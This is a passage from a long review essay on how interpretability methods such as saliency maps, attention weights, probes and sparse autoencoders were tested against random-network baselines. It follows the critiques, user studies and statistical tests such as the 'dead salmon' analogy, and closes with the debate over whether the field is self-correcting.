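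Chaszczewicz goes further and overstates the lack of testing, writing that nobody had evaluated SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, GradCAM or gradient times input quantitatively at that stage. Adebayo and colleagues list several numerical tests from before 2018. Wojciech Samek and colleagues, and Grégoire Montavon and colleagues, had altered the input and recorded the effect on the output. Piotr Dabkowski and Yarin Gal had proposed a measure based on entropy, and other researchers had checked whether maps locate objects, as Simonyan and colleagues did in 2013.

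Those tests might not have exposed the problem anyway. Even an edge detector can do well on a localization test, and guided backpropagation beat the plain gradient in the later blurring test by Binder and colleagues. Researchers who relied on such scores in 2016 could have become more confident in guided backpropagation. The tests did not compare the trained network with a null model, for which a faithful method should give a different result.

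### No ground truth

Nobody could prove a saliency map right, because there was no correct explanation to compare it with. That is a weaker reason for not trying to prove one wrong, since a randomization test needs no correct map, only two networks that differ in a known way.

Graph neural networks process data made of points and links, such as molecules. In 2019, Rex Ying and colleagues introduced GNNExplainer, which looks for the small part of a graph that most influences a prediction. They tested it from the start on artificial graphs in which a planted pattern determined the correct class, so they knew what it should find. Chaszczewicz nevertheless finds the same obstacles with explainers for these networks as with saliency maps and attention. If that is right, testing on artificial data with known answers does not prevent these obstacles, because a method can recover planted patterns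 and still fail on the tasks people want it for.

Researchers could check a probe's predictions against the labels linguists had given each word, such as noun or verb. But this left untested the claim they cared about most, that the network itself used the distinction between nouns and verbs.

### Explanations at little extra cost

Researchers added attention to networks because it improved predictions. The network computes the weights as part of each prediction, so colouring the words by weight takes almost no further work. This convenience probably explains more about why attention weights became popular as explanations than why saliency maps or probes did, because attention would have spread even if nobody had ever drawn a heat map. Jain and Wallace note that attention improved performance and that people often praised it for transparency as well.

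Saliency maps also took little effort to produce, although researchers had to choose to compute them. Chaszczewicz attributes their quick success partly to how easily they fit into ordinary deep-learning programs. That ease made rapid adoption possible, but it cannot explain why researchers left out the controls, since randomizing a network and computing the map again is also easy.

### Claims that rested on earlier claims

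Jain and Wallace took their statement of the common view of attention from *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, a 2016 paper by Jiwei Li and colleagues. The statement came to represent the case for attention, but the paper is about a different technique, which removes parts of a network's representation and records how the output changes. That technique is much closer to the deletion tests that researchers later used against attention.

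Some evidence did exist. Jain and Wallace mention a 2016 study by Nikolaos Pappas and Andrei Popescu-Belis, which found that attention weights correlated with human attention, and that the correlation was relatively strong when people agreed on an explanation. This supports the plausibility of attention weights as explanations, not their faithfulness, but a reader who did not separate the two could have taken it as confirmation.

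Researchers also adopted their way of evaluating saliency maps from earlier papers. Smilkov and colleagues justified judging maps by eye with the words "we follow prior work", which is direct evidence that precedent mattered to one influential method. The evidence is less direct for attention. Six papers made similar claims about it between 2015 and 2018, but Jain and Wallace did not trace whether the researchers had adopted the idea from one another or had each found it obvious.

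### Scores that looked like benchmark results

A probe produces an accuracy on a test set, like any other result in machine learning. A reader used to comparing classifiers could easily take 97% as a high score for the network's knowledge of grammar. This may be why probing spread, but it is the least documented of the proposed causes. Belinkov points out that accuracy needs a comparison, but this does not show that researchers adopted probes because of the score.

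The same feature may have helped with the correction. A researcher who already reports accuracy for four trained networks can add a random one as another row in the table. Zhang and Bowman did roughly that in 2018, and the random network's high score was easy to see. Making the same comparison in numbers for saliency maps required a new measure of similarity, and the first choice of measure was disputed. This difference could explain the shorter delay for probes, but that is a guess.

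### Data scientists and explanations they did not understand

Experiments with users can show whether people trust explanations too easily, but not why researchers adopted particular methods years earlier. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied two tools for tabular data. One was SHAP, applied to a model made of many decision trees. The other fits a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a user can plot every feature's contribution.

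Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then built these problems into a census dataset used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38 for 10% of the high earners, which made the predictions jump at that age. The researchers then watched eleven data scientists explore the data and the model with one of the tools.

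| Problem | Noticed by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by 38 for some high earners | 4 |
| Data from 1994 may not fit the present | 10 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two features | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| 20 misclassified people are too few to guide improvements | 8 |

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Participants thus trusted the pictures and the tool's popularity instead of checking, much as critics suspect researchers did.

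A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience tested this on a larger scale. About half saw the normal charts. The rest saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. The false charts lowered people's confidence in the model but made no significant difference to how reasonable people found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for use. Across all groups, only 18.3% rated the model's readiness low and 14.2% rated it neutral.

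Many people in the survey failed to notice a false explanation, but the survey doesn't show how much the charts added to their trust, because every participant saw charts of some kind. Some participants also based their rating on the model's performance figures, which stayed the same when the charts were false.

Two studies that Leavitt and Morcos cite are more relevant to saliency maps. In 2017, Arjun Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the maps did not help people predict what a network that answers questions about images would do. In 2020, Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues found that the maps only slightly improved people's predictions of a network's output for new images. The first result was available a year before the randomization tests, so there was already some reason to doubt that the maps helped people understand networks as much as they seemed to.

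### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Once several methods were available, users could notice a problem when the methods disagreed. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often encountered disagreement. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw values from different methods could not be compared.

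Krishna and colleagues based their measures on these answers. The following made-up example compares the three most important features in two explanations of a refused loan. Each feature's sign shows whether it counted for or against the refusal.

| Rank | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | credit score (+) | credit score (−) |
| 2 | salary (+) | age (−) |
| 3 | age (−) | debts (+) |

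The explanations share two of three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only credit score has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Only age has the same sign, so sign agreement is also 1/3. No feature matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement, the strictest measure, is 0.

On a network that classified news articles, rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. On tabular data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Because the two pairs measure different things, some disagreement between them is expected and need not mean that either is wrong.

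Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies (the paper's introduction gives the number as 24). Each saw five pairs of explanations for a network that predicted a criminal defendant's risk score from seven features. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input 7.0% of the time.

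About a third of the participants' reasons concerned a method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent its paper was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. In 23% of cases, people said that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data. A method's theory can be a sensible reason, but choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and would have favoured guided backpropagation for the same reason.

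In the paper, 86% of responses described either arbitrary rules for settling disagreements or no method at all. The responses came from 14 people who had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five did not know what to do, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but the result is consistent with the answers about the five pairs.

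### Warnings from 2016 and 2017

Several researchers saw the danger early. Zachary Lipton published *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* in June 2016, and Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim published *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* in February 2017. According to Leavitt and Morcos, both papers responded to a lack of consensus and rigour about what interpretability means, what it is for and how to study it.

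The practice continued despite these warnings. Li and colleagues' sentence about attention appeared six months after Lipton's paper. Kim co-authored *SmoothGrad*, which appeared four months after her call for rigour and relied on judging maps by eye. Ignorance of the problem therefore cannot fully explain why the practice continued. Leavitt and Morcos note that the early papers dealt largely with definitions and aims, while the technical failures emerged later. A researcher could agree that the field needed rigour and still have no specific reason to distrust guided backpropagation.

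In 2016, Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi showed in *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* that some saliency methods based on backpropagation discriminate poorly between neurons, so it is hard to tell from a map which neuron it is supposed to explain. This anticipated part of what Nie and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues found two years later. Adebayo and colleagues mention the paper in one sentence, and none of the later critics explains why its warning had so little effect. Perhaps it attracted less attention because it examined particular visualization methods rather than offering a general test that others could apply to their own, but no source confirms this.

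The general warnings may have taken time to have an effect. Jain and Wallace cite Lipton on transparency and thank him for comments on a draft. Adebayo and colleagues cite neither Lipton nor Doshi-Velez and Kim's call for rigour, but Kim was one of those colleagues, so the missing citations do not rule out influence.

### Critics who had built or used the methods

Much of the criticism came from people who had helped develop the methods. Kim co-wrote *SmoothGrad*, and later the November 2017 study by Kindermans and colleagues, the randomization tests and the remove-and-retrain test. In 2009, Dumitru Erhan had written one of the early papers that Adebayo and colleagues cite for the gradient method, and he later co-wrote the Kindermans study and the remove-and-retrain test. Adebayo and colleagues thank Martin Wattenberg, who also co-wrote *SmoothGrad*, for critical feedback, and a Google team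 for open-source code for the methods they tested.

Wallace had a similar history with attention. In 2016 he had presented a supervised form of it as interpretable, as he and Jain acknowledge in a footnote. They also thank Wiegreffe and Pinter, who later published the main reply, for comments on earlier versions of their paper.

People who know a method well are in a good position to find its faults, but they may also have a stake in the method that replaces it. Leavitt and Morcos observe that some critics used the weaknesses they found to design better saliency methods, and that others then found serious limitations in those. For instance, Sundararajan and colleagues showed that several earlier methods violated axioms they had proposed, and offered integrated gradients instead. Kindermans and colleagues then showed how much integrated gradients depends on the choice of baseline.

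The first challenge to probing came from a paper that relied on probes. Zhang and Bowman included a random network as a baseline for their own results.

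## What the field changed after the criticism, and what it did not

Researchers who propose a new saliency method now often run the randomization test on it, but some treat the test as a formality. The weakness it was designed to detect has reappeared with sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for looking inside language models.

### The randomization test in new papers

Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, proposed maps that separate the regions necessary for an image classifier's prediction from the regions sufficient for it. They remove a region, or keep it alone, and record the probability p of the predicted class:

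necessity = (p − p without the region) / p

sufficiency = p with the region alone / p

If p is 0.8, falls to 0.2 without a bird's head and is 0.6 with the head alone, both scores are 0.75.

For the randomization test, the SUNY paper replaced the weights of VGG-16 from the top layer down. It showed the resulting maps for one photograph, without a similarity score, and reported that SUNY passed because the maps changed. Most of the paper's other tests used every correctly classified image from two validation sets of 50,000 and 5,794 images. The change in the maps was also to be expected, because SUNY weights the network's feature maps by their effect on the class probability, and randomizing the top layer changes that probability.

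*Disentangling Visual Transformers* applies the test more carefully, using two correlation measures. The correlations were below 0.5 after the classification layer was randomized, and they levelled off as more layers were randomized. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but this does not follow, because random numbers would pass the test too.

The paper's better argument is the design of its network, HiT. HiT processes each patch of the image separately, and its class score is an exact sum of contributions from the patches, so the map needs no approximation. A patch's contribution still depends on the rest of the image, because the attention weights of all patches add up to 1. This design also makes HiT less accurate. The larger version classifies 75.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary transformer of similar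 size.

Both papers promote their own methods, and few researchers would publish a new method that fails the test. These two papers can't show that passing has become a formality everywhere. The 2026 paper on qZACH-ViT, for instance, also reported a score that looked like a failure.

Shared tools have made explanations easier to check. The ERASER benchmark of 2019, which Jain and Wallace helped create, contains texts in which people marked the passages that justify a label. It also measures how a model's prediction changes when the text lacks the words an explanation selects, and when it contains only those words. Quantus, a free software library that Hedström and colleagues released in 2022, includes the randomization test and many other measures.

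Researchers now have easy access to many measures but still have to choose among them. Xuan and colleagues introduced a new score, which they compute by removing or keeping the highlighted region, recording the class probability and dividing by the region's size. Their method, SUNY, scored better than most of the seven methods they compared it with. But SUNY builds its maps using nearly the same operation, which gave it an advantage.

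### Older methods still in use

Some papers still follow older habits. *GMAR* (2025) and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), for example, rely on attention rollout. Finding out how common such habits are would require sampling applied papers and counting how many present a map as the reason for a prediction without checking it.

Other papers have changed how they use the old methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* cites Jain and Wallace, does not treat attention maps as explanations, and uses rollout and GradCAM only for comparison. Picard and colleagues found that the fill-in for deleted pixels can change which method scores best, and the paper partly addresses this. One of its tests restores regions to an empty image, highest-scoring first, and averages the class probability along the way. On ImageNet, starting from a blank image, HiT's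 own maps scored 0.57, GradCAM 0.49 and rollout 0.40. The ranking was the same starting from a blurred image, with scores of 0.58, 0.53 and 0.45.

### Sparse autoencoders and random transformers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's representation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very long list, and to rebuild the representation from that sum. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, such as legal terminology. In symbols, a representation x becomes

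x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ, with most of the zⱼ equal to 0

The SAE's encoder computes the numbers zⱼ, and its decoder holds a list of directions dⱼ. For example, if the list contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the representation (1.2, 1.6) needs only one direction, because it equals 2 × (0.6, 0.8). Without the third direction, it would need both of the others. Each entry in the list is called a latent, and it is active when its zⱼ is not zero.

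An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to label, so researchers use a language model to label them. The model reads texts in which a latent is active and writes a description. It then predicts from the description where the latent is active in other texts, and the quality of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

Early results for sparse autoencoders were encouraging. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that its learned features scored higher for interpretability than its baselines on Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. They still scored higher when the scoring used only randomly selected text and left out the passages chosen because they activated a feature most. In the same year, Trenton Bricken and colleagues compared trained and random one-layer transformers and found that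 interpretability scores differed clearly between the two. Sparse autoencoders were therefore tested against a random network almost from the start, a control that saliency maps had lacked for years, but only on a very small network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the comparison to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on three kinds of random network:

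- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with every table of weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained word vectors left in place.

As a further control, the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so no word was recognizable. They scored 100 random latents for each SAE. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a description of each latent, then judged whether the words marked in a text as activating it were marked correctly. The score is the probability that a correct marking ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

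On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control with unrecognizable words stayed close to 0.5. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the representation were also often similar. On the smallest model, the random networks scored noticeably lower, which is consistent with the good 2023 results on Pythia-70M. The paper's title is therefore too broad, though its abstract limits the claim to "many settings".

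The SAEs found different things in the trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. A latent that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. In the trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks it tended to be lower and did not show this rise. A latent that is active only on "Paris" is easy to describe and predict, so it gets a high score without showing that the network has learned anything.

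A random network can produce such latents because words can still be identified after it scrambles them, as Zhang and Bowman had found in 2018. Heap and colleagues suggest two possible causes but don't settle which is right. Text may already have the sparse structure that an SAE is designed to find, with each concept appearing rarely, and a random network may preserve it. Or the random network may add some of this structure itself.

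In defence of SAEs, Heap and colleagues also mention that a random network still computes something simple, which an SAE may describe faithfully. Yona and Greenfeld had made a similar point about saliency maps of handwritten digits. But a researcher who sees only a high average score still can't tell whether the latents reflect learned concepts or single words. Heap and colleagues themselves moved towards this narrower criticism of the score, changing their paper's title from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* to one critical of the metrics.

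### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. Before doing this, they tested SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each data point. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct total number of latents and the correct number of active ones, and counted how many of the true directions each SAE found.

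When all directions were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance in the data but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is usual in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7 to 9%, mostly the common ones. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that an SAE has found the right directions, but TopK's success when directions were equally common shows that the failure is not inherent in SAEs.

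For the main test, they trained SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. Each SAE had 73,728 latents for a representation of 2,304 numbers. One baseline had a frozen decoder, so its directions stayed random. Another had a frozen encoder, in which random weights determined what each latent responded to and training could adjust only its threshold. In a third, the soft-frozen decoder, training could move each direction a little, as long as its cosine similarity with the random starting direction stayed at least 0.8.

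Single figures in the table are for 160 active latents, and ranges are for 160 or more. In the editing test, researchers alter latents to change one fact, such as which country the model places Paris in, without changing other facts about Paris.

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, JumpReLU SAE | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
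| Editing facts, BatchTopK SAE | 0.72 to 0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen BatchTopK sparse autoencoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this is true mainly of the soft-frozen one, which is much less random than it sounds. A direction d that has a cosine of 0.8 with its random start r can be written as

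d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training is free to choose u, so a latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction that had nothing to do with its starting point. The encoder is also fully trained. The soft-frozen SAE therefore shows that small adjustments to a random list are enough for high scores, which is informative, but it is not a null model. The fully frozen SAEs are closer to one, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

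The evidence against one common test, sparse probing, is stronger. Researchers pick the single latent that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measure its accuracy. With 225 active latents, the BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one, and the SAE with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. When there are tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by accident. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, about seven of 73,728 will.

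Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They say new SAEs should, at a minimum, clearly beat the frozen baselines. Adebayo and colleagues ended their 2018 paper on saliency maps with almost the same caution.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar gap between scores and features without using random baselines. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction and sparse probing results came close to those of the 500-million-token SAE, and interpretability scores were sometimes higher. But when they paired latents one to one between the two SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% matched closely at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million.

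The unmatched latents are not necessarily noise. Ghosh and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable latents tend to lie together in small groups of dimensions that reappear in other SAEs. A plane can be described by many different pairs of directions, so two SAEs can find the same plane and list different latents for it. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a summary of what a representation contains, but it doesn't support the claim that one particular latent is the model's concept of honesty.

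### How to test a result against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software reported that parts of the salmon's brain responded to the emotions shown. The software had tested each small region of the brain separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions passed by chance.

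The paper repeats this with BERT. It passes 300 film-review sentences through a version with random weights, summarizes each layer by a few main directions of variation, and tests whether a sentence's position along each direction correlates with whether it is positive or negative. Several correlations pass the usual 5% threshold. The paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple tests to show what an uncorrected analysis returns, as the salmon study did. On pure noise, 200 such tests would produce about ten false positives.

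A correction for multiple tests removes these false findings, but not the more difficult ones. A probe on the random BERT also predicts sentiment better than guessing, and no correction will change that, because the information about the words is really there. The comparison has to be with random networks instead of with guessing. The test runs the same analysis on the trained network and on B random networks and computes

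p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe reaches 86% on the trained network, and the researcher also probes 20 random networks. If none of them reaches 86%, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one does, p is 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

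Twenty random networks are enough for one test but not for many. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT and applies the simplest correction, dividing the threshold by the number of tests, needs a p-value below 0.0042, which requires at least 239 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network needs fewer, because it is a single test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the first, probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin on every layer of trained BERT, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. This doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers and the experiment used only 1,000 sentences. In the second task, part of speech, only the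 middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. This time the random networks kept the trained word vectors, to test what the later layers add. Probes on the word vectors alone already explained about 45% of the variation in location. The random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and the difference was clear by the last layers. The random network has to be chosen to fit the claim, because a researcher who had also randomized the word vectors would have credited the whole network with knowledge that was mostly in the trained word vectors.

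The test is a minimum requirement, as the paper says. Passing it shows that training increased the score, but not that the network uses what the probe found or that the explanation is the only one that fits.

### When several explanations fit equally well

More data or more random networks can reduce statistical error, but they can't resolve non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as the deeper cause of the field's failures and gives a small example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1.

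An explanation here is a circuit, the set of units that supposedly produce the output, with the other unit fixed at 0. The first two columns of numbers show the output in normal operation, and the last two show it when the researcher forces one unit to 1 while the input is 0.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
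| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In normal operation, all three circuits reproduce the network perfectly. A researcher who prefers the smallest circuit still has no basis in the data for choosing between A and B. Only the forced values single out the circuit with both units. Large networks often have such duplicate pathways, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

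The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, instead of whichever one the method happens to return. Jain and Wallace had raised the same problem for attention in 2019 with their alternative heat maps.

The paper argues against waiting for better methods instead of adding statistics, because many of the better methods proposed so far, such as smaller probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers reinvented case by case. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

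### Two readings of the record

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the magazine *AI Frontiers*, that this history is a reason to invest less in such research. Their main target is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its individual parts, but their examples include both saliency maps and SAEs. They write that new findings have regularly caused excitement, that none has "stood the test of time", and that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". They cite Google DeepMind's announcement in March 2025 that it was giving this work lower priority. In one of DeepMind's tests, SAEs had detected harmful requests less well than a simple baseline.

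They also think the failures happened because an advanced model's behaviour is too complex to fit in an explanation people can grasp. The model's weights fill terabytes, while people can only grasp an explanation of about a paragraph. If so short a summary captured the model's behaviour, a much smaller model should have been able to do the same job. A summary that leaves out rare cases is of little use for safety, because rare cases are often the dangerous ones.

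This argument is strong against attempts to explain a whole model but weaker against attempts to answer narrower questions, such as whether a classifier relies on a watermark, which can have a short answer even in a very large network. The essay also simplifies the history by describing saliency maps as a single method whose output barely changed under randomization. The plain gradient did change, and later work narrowed the finding even for guided backpropagation.

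Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. It looks for patterns of activity across many units and changes them to steer a model. Their essay reports successes in steering, which are better evidence than a convincing picture, but it mentions no comparison with random networks or random directions. Representation engineering needs those controls as much as probes do, because it also finds directions in representations.

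The other reading is that the field is correcting itself in the ordinary way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* comes closest to defending this view. It compares interpretability with neuroscience after the dead salmon study and with psychology after its replication crisis, when many published findings failed to replicate. Both fields adopted stricter methods, such as registering a study's analysis in advance, and the paper argues that interpretability can now build its own safeguards. It also describes an advantage over other sciences, which is that researchers can inspect every part of a network, intervene anywhere and easily make random versions. But this optimism is about what the field can do next, and the paper is as critical of past work as Hendrycks and Hiscott are.

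The history of SAEs gives this reading some support. Bricken and colleagues compared trained and random networks in the same year that SAEs became popular for language models, and Heap and colleagues did so for much larger models in January 2025. For saliency maps of deep image networks, the randomization test came only after five years. The criticism also changed what researchers worked on, since DeepMind reduced its work on SAEs after its own disappointing results. Hendrycks and Hiscott count that decision as evidence of failure, but DeepMind was also correcting itself by publishing a negative result and acting on it.

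The two readings disagree more about how to judge the field than about the facts. Researchers can be good at finding their own mistakes and still produce few explanations that anyone can use. Hendrycks and Hiscott ask for results that justify the money and talent, so a better record of self-correction would not answer them. Researchers would need explanations that pass the controls and also let people detect or fix a problem better than a simpler method does.
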